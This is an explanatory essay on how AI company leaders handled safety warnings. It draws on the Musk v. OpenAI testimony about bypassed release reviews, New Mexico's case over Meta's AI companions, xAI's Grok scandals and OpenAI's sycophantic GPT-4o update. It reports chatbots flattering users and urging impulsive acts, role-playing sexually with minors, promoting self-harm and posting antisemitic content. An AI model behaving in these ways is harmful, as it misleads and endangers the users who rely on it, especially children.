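Like Royer's research on failed projects, accident inquiries leave out the cases that ended well and are open to hindsight. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the Tempe crash "predictable and avoidable". Yet Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times, so anyone betting on a single trip should have expected it to end safely. The danger came from repetition. If each trip carried a one in 50,000 chance of a fatal crash, and the trips were independent, the chance of at least one such crash in 50,000 trips would be

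$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

An AI model that answers millions of people a day repeats a small risk far more often than Uber's cars did. An executive who correctly believes that any one conversation is almost certainly harmless can therefore still be wrong to release the model.

The OceanGate case applies less directly to AI developers. Its engineers could consult established standards for pressure vessels, while AI safety testers often have to argue about what a test result means. OceanGate was also a small company controlled by one man, and large AI developers have more layers of review. But the case shows that written protocols offer little protection if the chief executive can disregard them and dismiss whoever objects. It also suggests that leaders may not be careful enough even if they have to use their own product, since Rush risked his life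 on the Titan without having it independently reviewed.

Uber's self-driving unit was an AI developer, and it tested its product among people who had not agreed to take part. Federal regulators asked such companies only for voluntary safety reports. The NTSB found that 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. In the OceanGate case, Jason Neubauer, who chaired the Coast Guard's board, called for stronger oversight of operators whose new ideas fall outside existing rules.

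AI developers may also be harder to investigate after harm occurs. The crash in Tempe had an exact time, a victim and data recorded by the car. If a chatbot slightly worsens the mental health of thousands of users, there may be no single event for an agency to investigate, and internal warnings may come out only through lawsuits or former employees.

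## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's release reviews and its 2023 board

One such lawsuit reached trial in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case was mainly about money and control, but former executives and directors also testified about releases that reportedly bypassed a safety review, and about why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, five days before he returned.

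### Musk's interest and the verdict

Musk has his own AI developer, xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), he could benefit from hindering a competitor. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Ruwitch, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He also asked the court to undo the for-profit conversion and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was trying to damage a rival.

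After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and that they did not decide whether his complaint was justified. The verdict therefore leaves open whether the witnesses were right about OpenAI's safety reviews. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

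### What testimony adds to press reports

Journalists had already reported much of this from interviews and internal documents. Witnesses in a lawsuit, however, risk prosecution if they lie, and the other side's lawyers can expose the limits of their answers by questioning them. Musk's lawyers hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to give an expert opinion on how nonprofits should behave, and he criticised OpenAI on several points. But his opinion assumed that Musk's lawyer had described the facts to him accurately, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case.

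Witnesses under oath can still misremember, and lawyers choose what to ask. Three of the most important witnesses, the former technology chief Mira Murati and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, appeared in recorded depositions. The judge also restricted the subject, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Neither side therefore had to establish whether any OpenAI model was dangerous. After two weeks, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document", and the judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed.

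### The Deployment Safety Board

The disputed releases involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up together to review models. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft (2023) described the joint board in a policy statement for the British government's AI safety summit. The two companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later use in a product. For each review, staff prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. The file could include the results of deliberate attacks on the model and tests by outsiders.

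Microsoft says the process began in 2021, before any law required it, and that the companies used it for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also ran its own later safety review, which examined each model as part of a finished product.

Each of the two companies could object to the other's plans, but both wanted products based on the same models. The joint board could review a release only if someone brought it the model first.

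### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation of the incident by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know they were trying GPT-4. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

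Bing's new chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that it was called Sydney and was in love with him. Users in India appear to have had problems with it months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). At the time, Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". This statement could be true of the first tests but omit the later one. Microsoft also denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had.

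It is less clear whether Altman knew about the test at the time. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not. McCauley heard of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, lists the test among the things Altman failed to tell the board. He was withholding information only if he knew about the test by the time of the board meeting.

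According to the same summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This allegation is more direct than the one about India and easier to check, because it concerns something Altman said and the joint board's records should show what it approved.

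Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, thought the model used in India posed little risk but was concerned about the precedent, TechCrunch reported. Her argument is persuasive because a company that skips a review when a model seems harmless is relying on the judgment that the review should test. The companies could have exempted low-risk models by setting higher thresholds for review, but they had chosen to include GPT-4.

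### GPT-4 Turbo

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reported that she had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She could check Altman's claim because he had said who gave the clearance, which made it much easier to test than a vague assurance that the model was fine.

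When questioning Schizer, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the broader allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, without any safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati's answers concern what Altman told her about the lawyers' advice, and they don't establish that the model was released without a review.

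A conflict between two accounts also does not prove that Altman lied. He could have misunderstood Kwon or treated a tentative remark as a decision. Murati worked closely with Altman and did not believe him, which is significant evidence, but a message Kwon wrote at the time would be stronger.

Bypassing a safety review differs from the deaf effect because it leaves an executive with no warning to ignore. The executive can later say truthfully that no reviewer called the model dangerous. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments, people who had made the original choice read critical reports about as readily as favourable ones. But reading those reports did not delay anything, while a safety review can delay a launch, so an executive has a reason to avoid it that the participants did not have.

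### The directors dismiss Altman

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said at the trial that he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also compiled memos, one of which opens with a list of behaviour he attributed to Altman, starting with "Lying", Tech Brew reports. Murati told directors about her own doubts, and she, Sutskever and Toner began to document what Altman did. Some directors took the memos as proof that Altman "could not be trusted" with the future of humanity, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

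The directors also complained that Altman kept them uninformed. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication with the board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but her account here resembles Toner's. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he did not benefit from it.

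McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told its members. She described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. On 16 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

### Why Altman returned

The announcement did not persuade the people whose support the directors needed. By 18 November, an internal memo had cited a "breakdown in communication", not "malfeasance", as the cause, and investors were trying to reinstate Altman, according to headlines on the page of The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. He was already discussing a new AI venture. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a mass employee revolt and Altman's brief stint at Microsoft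 before he returned. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Murati had raised doubts about Altman but still wanted him to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified. When Altman asked her by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

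These positions are consistent, because someone can distrust a chief executive and still think removing him without a workable plan will wreck the company. Murati reportedly said that safety was not her main concern. In her testimony she objected to Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some interest in OpenAI's reputation, but her support for Altman's return makes it harder to dismiss her criticism as a grudge.

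Asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so," but said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not told the truth. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Axios reports, and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Other witnesses also rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that the mission was "still front-and-center", California Insider reported.

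Outside court, Altman gave the New Yorker another explanation for his changing commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who is absolutely certain and never changes course, but that AI changes extremely quickly. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about broken promises, and a leader who never revises a decision is the kind most likely to escalate commitment. But it does not answer the allegation that he misreported what the safety board had approved or what the lawyers had advised.

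McCauley resigned after Altman's return. Campbell testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. An independent investigation later examined the allegations behind Altman's dismissal but produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the testimony.

### Jan Leike's resignation

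In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. He wrote on X that the company had let safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products", Nolan reports. OpenAI's board soon set up a new safety committee.

Leike was not under oath, and he moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The head of a research team may also naturally think it deserves more resources. But OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to his team in mid-2023, and Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's investigation, says the team received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If those figures are right, Leike's complaint had a measurable basis beyond his impression of the company's culture. His complaint was still about priorities across the whole company, not a leader's persistence with one project.

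### Whether OpenAI's leaders escalated

Altman had a personal stake in OpenAI's success, mainly through his reputation and position. Bloomberg reports that he has repeatedly denied holding shares directly, and that he confirmed in court an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he once ran. This stake meets the first condition only loosely, because it doesn't by itself tie him to an earlier decision about GPT-4 Turbo. Microsoft made the decision in India.

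The main thing missing from these cases is bad news about an existing commitment. Murati testified about a GPT-4 Turbo review that Altman said was unnecessary, not about a fault found in the model. OpenAI's reported advice against the Indian test is closer to a risk warning. But it came before the test, so Microsoft may have made a poor first decision by ignoring it, rather than escalating an earlier one. Without bad news, the third condition, that the commitment continued afterwards, can't be met either.

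The testimony also includes no comparison with someone less invested. Another chief executive who wanted an early launch might have been just as keen to avoid a review. Murati checked the same claim about the lawyers, but that shows only that she doubted Altman's word, and she might still have chosen to release the model.

The evidence on candour is much stronger. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described reasons to distrust Altman, and some of them had seen different events first-hand. Their accounts are not fully independent, because they shared concerns and documents in 2023, but they still support a serious complaint about how he dealt with colleagues and directors. If that complaint is right, his conduct also makes escalation harder to prevent, because directors who don't know what the reviewers decided can't offer a more detached judgment on a release.

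The staff and investors who wanted Altman back were not clearly escalating their commitment to him. The directors had given them little evidence to act on, and the reason Murati gave was the damage still to come, not that OpenAI had already invested too much in Altman to let him go.

### A board with more power on paper than in practice

OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete formal control of the company, and its only duty was to the nonprofit's mission. McCauley testified that she had believed the structure could "resist pressure from investors". Microsoft had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval, whereas directors at most companies where the chief executive is also a project's main champion have to worry about shareholders who like the results.

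The directors could dismiss Altman, but making the dismissal last was harder. Employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire both them and Altman. Microsoft also provided the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed its models. The directors could therefore have kept legal control of OpenAI while losing most of its staff and resources. Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* recounts that staff and Microsoft both pushed for Altman's return.

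Employees can add to this kind of pressure even if they share a board's doubts. Someone who would happily work under a new chief executive may still pledge to leave if most colleagues are going, because there will be little left to stay for. The number of people who demand a leader's return is therefore a poor measure of how many trust him.

The directors weakened their position by saying so little about their reasons, perhaps to protect the executives who had given them evidence and still worked at OpenAI. Employees had to weigh a vague accusation against an immediate threat to their jobs, and even Murati, who had helped document Altman's conduct, wanted a better explanation.

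Dismissing the chief executive was also a blunt way to deal with a disputed release. A board that delays one model is less likely to have to reverse its decision, because it doesn't force every employee to choose between the company and its chief executive. But directors can't delay a release they don't know about, and OpenAI's board had learned about ChatGPT from social media.

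## Court filings and staff accounts from Meta and xAI

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uncovered messages that employees wrote while the company was still making its decisions, whereas witnesses at the OpenAI trial described decisions from memory more than two years later. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children. He obtained the messages through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, and some became public on 26 January 2026. The messages are about AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character and can keep up a friendship or romance with a user.

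Outsiders have no comparable record from Musk's company xAI. Most of what they know about its decisions on its chatbot Grok comes from former employees.

### Warnings about Meta's companions

DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the messages. Meta released the companions in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, its head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic companions under the age of 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors".

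Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, feared that sexual conversations could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked in an email, and he predicted a backlash from society.

The views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, appear only second-hand. In February 2024 an unnamed employee said that he wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romances with underage characters. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. He also thought the company should describe its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

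In a March exchange about parental controls, one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group "pushed back stating Mark decision". According to the same exchange, staff were working on romance chatbots that would be available to users under 18.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He also pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. This is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since Zuckerberg apparently accepted Sinha's warning, the most striking in the filing. But he apparently overruled the staff on parental controls.

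The word "apparently" is necessary because Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited. The phrase "Mark decision" comes from an employee describing what managers had told staff about someone else's decision. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to invoke the chief executive's name. Zuckerberg may also have answered a narrower question, such as whether to delay the launch until the controls were ready.

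### From launch to withdrawal

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age, and that some played overtly sexualized children. If the February 2024 message described Zuckerberg's position accurately, Meta had failed to enforce a limit that its chief executive supported. The Journal also reported that he had wanted looser restrictions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a Meta spokesperson denied the company had overlooked protections for young people.

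In August, Reuters revealed that Meta's written guidelines had permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the passage an error and said it was changing its policies. Later that month, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that advises families about technology, found that Meta AI's chatbots readily promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Meta AI was still open to users as young as 13, and the nonprofit recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

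Common Sense Media also found that parents could not monitor or block the conversations. Meta later told Engadget that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram. Both statements can be true if parents could see that a conversation took place but could not read or stop it.

In October 2025, about 19 months after the "Mark decision" message, Meta announced that it would build parental controls. In January 2026, a week before the state's filing became public, it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until the new version was ready. Meta may have changed its mind about the risk, but it also had a legal reason to act because the trial was about to start.

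### The trial and its outcome

Each side influenced which documents the public saw. The state chose which messages to include in its filing, but complained that Meta had refused to hand over all its chatbot records. Meta's lawyers considered the missing records irrelevant, according to Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit*. Meta also asked the judge to bar any reference to chatbots from the jury trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who once defended the company, called this and some of its other requests "quite aggressive" in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), though he said there might be a specific reason for them.

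Selective quotation matters because employees of a large company write so many messages. Suppose they send 2,000 about their chief executive's views on a product, and 1% make the executive look callous because of a careless phrase or a misunderstanding. The plaintiff then has 20 damning messages to quote, even if the executive behaved reasonably. But selective quotation can't account for the chatbots' lack of parental controls, which Common Sense Media confirmed from outside the company.

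Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes test results reported during the trial. Meta had not released the product, so the results do not measure how its released companions behaved. If Meta held the product back because of the results, they would be an example of a warning that the company heeded.

On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, Fortune (2026) reported. It counted 75,000 violations of state consumer law at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or $375 million in total. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. Meta said it would appeal, a process Torrez expects to take "months,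 if not years", according to News From The States.

Chatbots take up only a few paragraphs of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's "exasperated surprise" that people had not used the chatbots as instructed. He thought Meta should have expected misuse, since it had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers evade its safety tools. He ordered new limits for users in New Mexico. The table compares these limits with the positions in the 2024 messages.

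| Restriction | Safety staff, 2024 | Zuckerberg's reported position, 2024 | Court order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' romantic chats with underage characters | Block | Block | Meta must prevent them |
| Sexual or romantic chats with teenagers | Some objected | Block explicit chats, at least for younger teenagers | Meta must prevent them for everyone under 18 |
| Parental controls to turn chatbots off | Pushed for them | Rejected them | No specific order |

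Biedscheid limited his remedies to Facebook and Instagram, although teenagers had also been able to reach Meta AI through WhatsApp. He refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure. Meta must instead report its progress to the court twice a year. He also credited the company with "significant improvements" in protecting adolescents during the case.

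The judgment does not discuss Zuckerberg's role, and the jury did not have to decide who had approved the chatbots. The state's victory therefore does not confirm its claim that Zuckerberg drove the decision.

### Whether Zuckerberg escalated

Most of the dated messages concern Meta's initial decision about what the companions would do. Safety staff objected while Meta was still making that decision, and Zuckerberg reportedly overruled some of them. That would be an example of the deaf effect, and perhaps a bad decision, but not escalation of commitment, because he did not yet have a failing commitment to defend.

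Escalation could have begun in 2025, after journalists and outside testers reported what the chatbots were doing. If the employees were right about parental controls, Zuckerberg had a personal tie to the earlier choice, which meets the first condition. The reports meet the second condition reasonably well because, although they came from outsiders, those outsiders had tested the product and Meta could repeat their tests.

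The third condition is harder to judge. Meta kept the companions open to teenagers for about nine months after the Journal's article, but during that time it also rewrote its guidelines and promised the controls it had earlier refused. This looks more like a slow retreat under public pressure than escalation. The dated messages all come from early 2024, so they do not show who kept teenagers' access open in 2025 or why.

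Clegg is the best available comparison for the fourth condition because he was a senior executive with responsibilities well beyond child safety. He thought the approach was unwise, but his job included anticipating political trouble, and he did not have to make the product succeed. A new chief executive would have had to consider both the politics and the product's success, and might have accepted more risk than Clegg wanted.

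The judgment contains clearer evidence of persistence on another product. Meta found in a June 2019 test that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who cultivate children for abuse, belonged to teenagers. In October 2020, an employee attributed 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors to a feature that suggests people to follow. In 2026, Biedscheid still considered such recommendations the main source of exploitation. But the judgment does not identify who made these decisions, and a company can keep a harmful feature for years without any one leader defending an earlier choice.

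The messages therefore support a complaint that Meta went ahead over its staff's objections. The case that Zuckerberg escalated is much weaker, and supporting it would require records from 2025.

### Grok before and after the image scandal

When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it promised the chatbot would answer questions most other chatbots refused. *When Guardrails Collapse*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says Musk later pushed his team to loosen Grok's restrictions to make it more "engaging", although staff warned that it was not ready. The commentary, by Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, relies on other people's reporting. She describes the safety team as "tiny, overstretched, and often sidelined", but does not say how many people were on it.

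Shafiabady also writes that xAI reportedly asked staff to sign waivers acknowledging that they would see disturbing content. She takes this as a sign that the company expected Grok to produce harmful material and was preparing to tolerate it. The waivers are weak evidence of that, because a careful company would also need to warn the people who test its filters.

In early 2026, users had Grok undress people in photographs, and some of the sexualized images were of children. Several countries moved to restrict or ban the service. Shafiabady reports that xAI dismissed the criticism as media hostility. Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January the company announced measures to stop Grok on X, its social network, from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. Tangermann reports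 in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* that sexual images of children were still a major problem on X in February.

Tangermann cites interviews that two former xAI employees gave anonymously to The Verge, a technology news site. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. The same person said employees survived "by shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If that is accurate, some warnings probably never reached him.

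By then, half of xAI's 12 founders had left. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The departures don't show whether he or his critics were right. Former employees also complained that xAI was only catching up with its competitors, and several had used money from its merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, to start their own businesses.

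Anonymity lets people speak without risking their careers, but it hides how they know what they claim. A source who heard Musk reject a filter is a better witness to his motives than one who guessed them from the product. The Decoder and Tangermann both draw on The Verge's interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he claims that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. His departure came several months before the image scandal.

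Kim was concerned about discrimination and weapons of mass destruction. *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the complaint, adds that Kim saw his fears confirmed in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". X took Grok offline and changed its instructions. Kim then worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. If this account is accurate, the anonymous claim of "zero safety" is an exaggeration, because xAI employed at least one person to do safety work after that failure.

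The complaint presents Kim as a whistleblower and argues that xAI's neglect may have broken laws on consumer protection, unfair business practices and weapons, among others. Neither company had commented by 11 June, when 凤凰网 published the Chinese news report *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). Companies often save their response for court, so their silence is not an admission.

Kim has interests of his own. He filed the suit days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most damage. He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that he repeated his criticisms at a New York City Council hearing in October. Repeating the allegations there made them better known but did not corroborate them.

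Kim's central claim is easier to check than the anonymous ones. A calendar would show whether he had a presentation scheduled, and emails might show when managers decided to dismiss him and whether they knew about the presentation. The timing would mean little if they had already decided for another reason, but xAI would have more to explain if the decision came within days of the invitation to present. Even records that showed why Kim lost his job might not show what Musk knew about his warnings.

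### Whether Musk escalated

Musk is closely tied to the original choice because he founded xAI and offered the public a chatbot with fewer restrictions. The "MechaHitler" episode was bad news about that choice, and it was public. If Kim's account is right, a knowledgeable xAI employee was also warning of further trouble.

Whether Musk's commitment continued depends on whether it was to particular features or to a broader aim. xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025 and restricted its image editing in January 2026, but the former employee's account suggests that Musk kept to the larger aim of a less restricted chatbot. The chief information officer in Gogan and colleagues' study did much the same with his software methods.

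If xAI loosened Grok's image tools after July 2025, knowing what had already gone wrong, that would be stronger evidence of escalation than a failure to fix them quickly. The anonymous accounts do not date Musk's instructions precisely enough to show whether this happened. They also suggest that xAI, which was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, may have offered adult content because its rivals did not. A newly hired chief executive could have made the same choice. Musk's record is consistent with escalation, but it is unclear whether the fourth condition is met.

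### A public principle as a personal stake

Zuckerberg and Musk may both have acted on a sincere principle about free expression, which could explain their persistence even if they had no personal stake. Someone who believes that adults should be free to discuss sex with a chatbot will resist restrictions from the start and continue to resist them after repeated warnings, because they disagree with the safety staff about values. A successor with the same values would also disagree with the staff.

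Announcing a principle gives a person a reputation to protect, as public decisions did in Ronay and colleagues' experiments. Musk promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, so each new filter lets critics say he was wrong. If he equates safety with censorship, he may also see a tester who reports a faulty filter as a political opponent, who would be as easy to discount as the opponent in Nuijten's experiments.

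If a leader is acting on a principle rather than protecting a stake in the outcome, the principle should support the decision. Freedom of choice is a reason to let adults have racy conversations. But parental controls give parents more choice, so the principle Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to emphasize is a poor reason to reject them. Opposition to censorship is likewise a poor reason to let strangers undress someone in a photograph without consent. A leader who resists restrictions in such cases probably has another motive, which could as easily be revenue as pride.

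A public principle can therefore be a personal stake, but under the fourth condition the better comparison is with someone who holds the same principle and has never defended it in public, or with the leader's own earlier, private view. Safety officers who never shared the principle would have decided differently for that reason alone. In February 2024 Zuckerberg reportedly supported two limits before outsiders knew of the dispute. If he had then opposed those limits when critics demanded them, his public position would be a likely cause. Instead, Meta tightened its rules after the criticism. The former employees' accounts of Musk don't describe an earlier private view that could be compared in this way.

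## Three OpenAI decisions reversed or held back after warnings

Meta and xAI tightened their chatbots' rules after outsiders exposed what the chatbots were doing. OpenAI has also reversed or held back products, including three that its own testers or advisers had warned against: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a planned erotic mode, and a model that did badly on tests of honesty. These cases may help explain what makes a company's leaders change course.

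Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements, such as blog posts, in which the company chooses what to disclose and faces no cross-examination. Its admissions of error are therefore more believable than its claims to have acted responsibly.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

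During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

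Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But experienced staff also talk to each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

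OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It released the update because the users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The user test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had partly trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, and such ratings were also among the things its user tests measured. A model that had learned to please people would probably pass, whether or not it was good for them. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious flaw of this kind, and that flawed and sound updates pass the user test equally often. A pass then reveals nothing about the flaw. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Once they report unease, the chance that the update is flawed becomes

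$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = 0.25.$$

With these invented figures, a vague feeling raises the estimated risk from one in ten to one in four, which would justify at least a short delay if waiting did little harm.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

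The launch seems to have been a misjudgment of the evidence rather than an escalation of commitment. Managers overruled a warning, but it was imprecise and the numbers pointed the other way, so someone with no stake in the update might well have launched it too. They reversed the decision within days of getting clear bad news. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't identify who approved the launch, so outsiders can't judge anyone's personal stake. The decision was also unusually easy to reverse. The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so no executive had a public promise to defend.

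OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The first promise addresses the mistake directly, but it gives no guide to how serious testers' doubts must be to block a launch, so an executive who wants to launch could still decide that they are too slight.

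In its first explanation, published earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It disclosed the testers' doubts only in its second. Without that post, the public might have thought that no one at the company had noticed the problem.

### The postponed adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X, without warning his employees, that ChatGPT would get an erotic mode for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the post frustrated people inside the company, partly because OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing and AI only hours earlier. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," Altman wrote. He also reportedly suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

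When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member cited users who had become intensely attached to ChatGPT and then died by suicide, and feared that the new mode could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead anyway.

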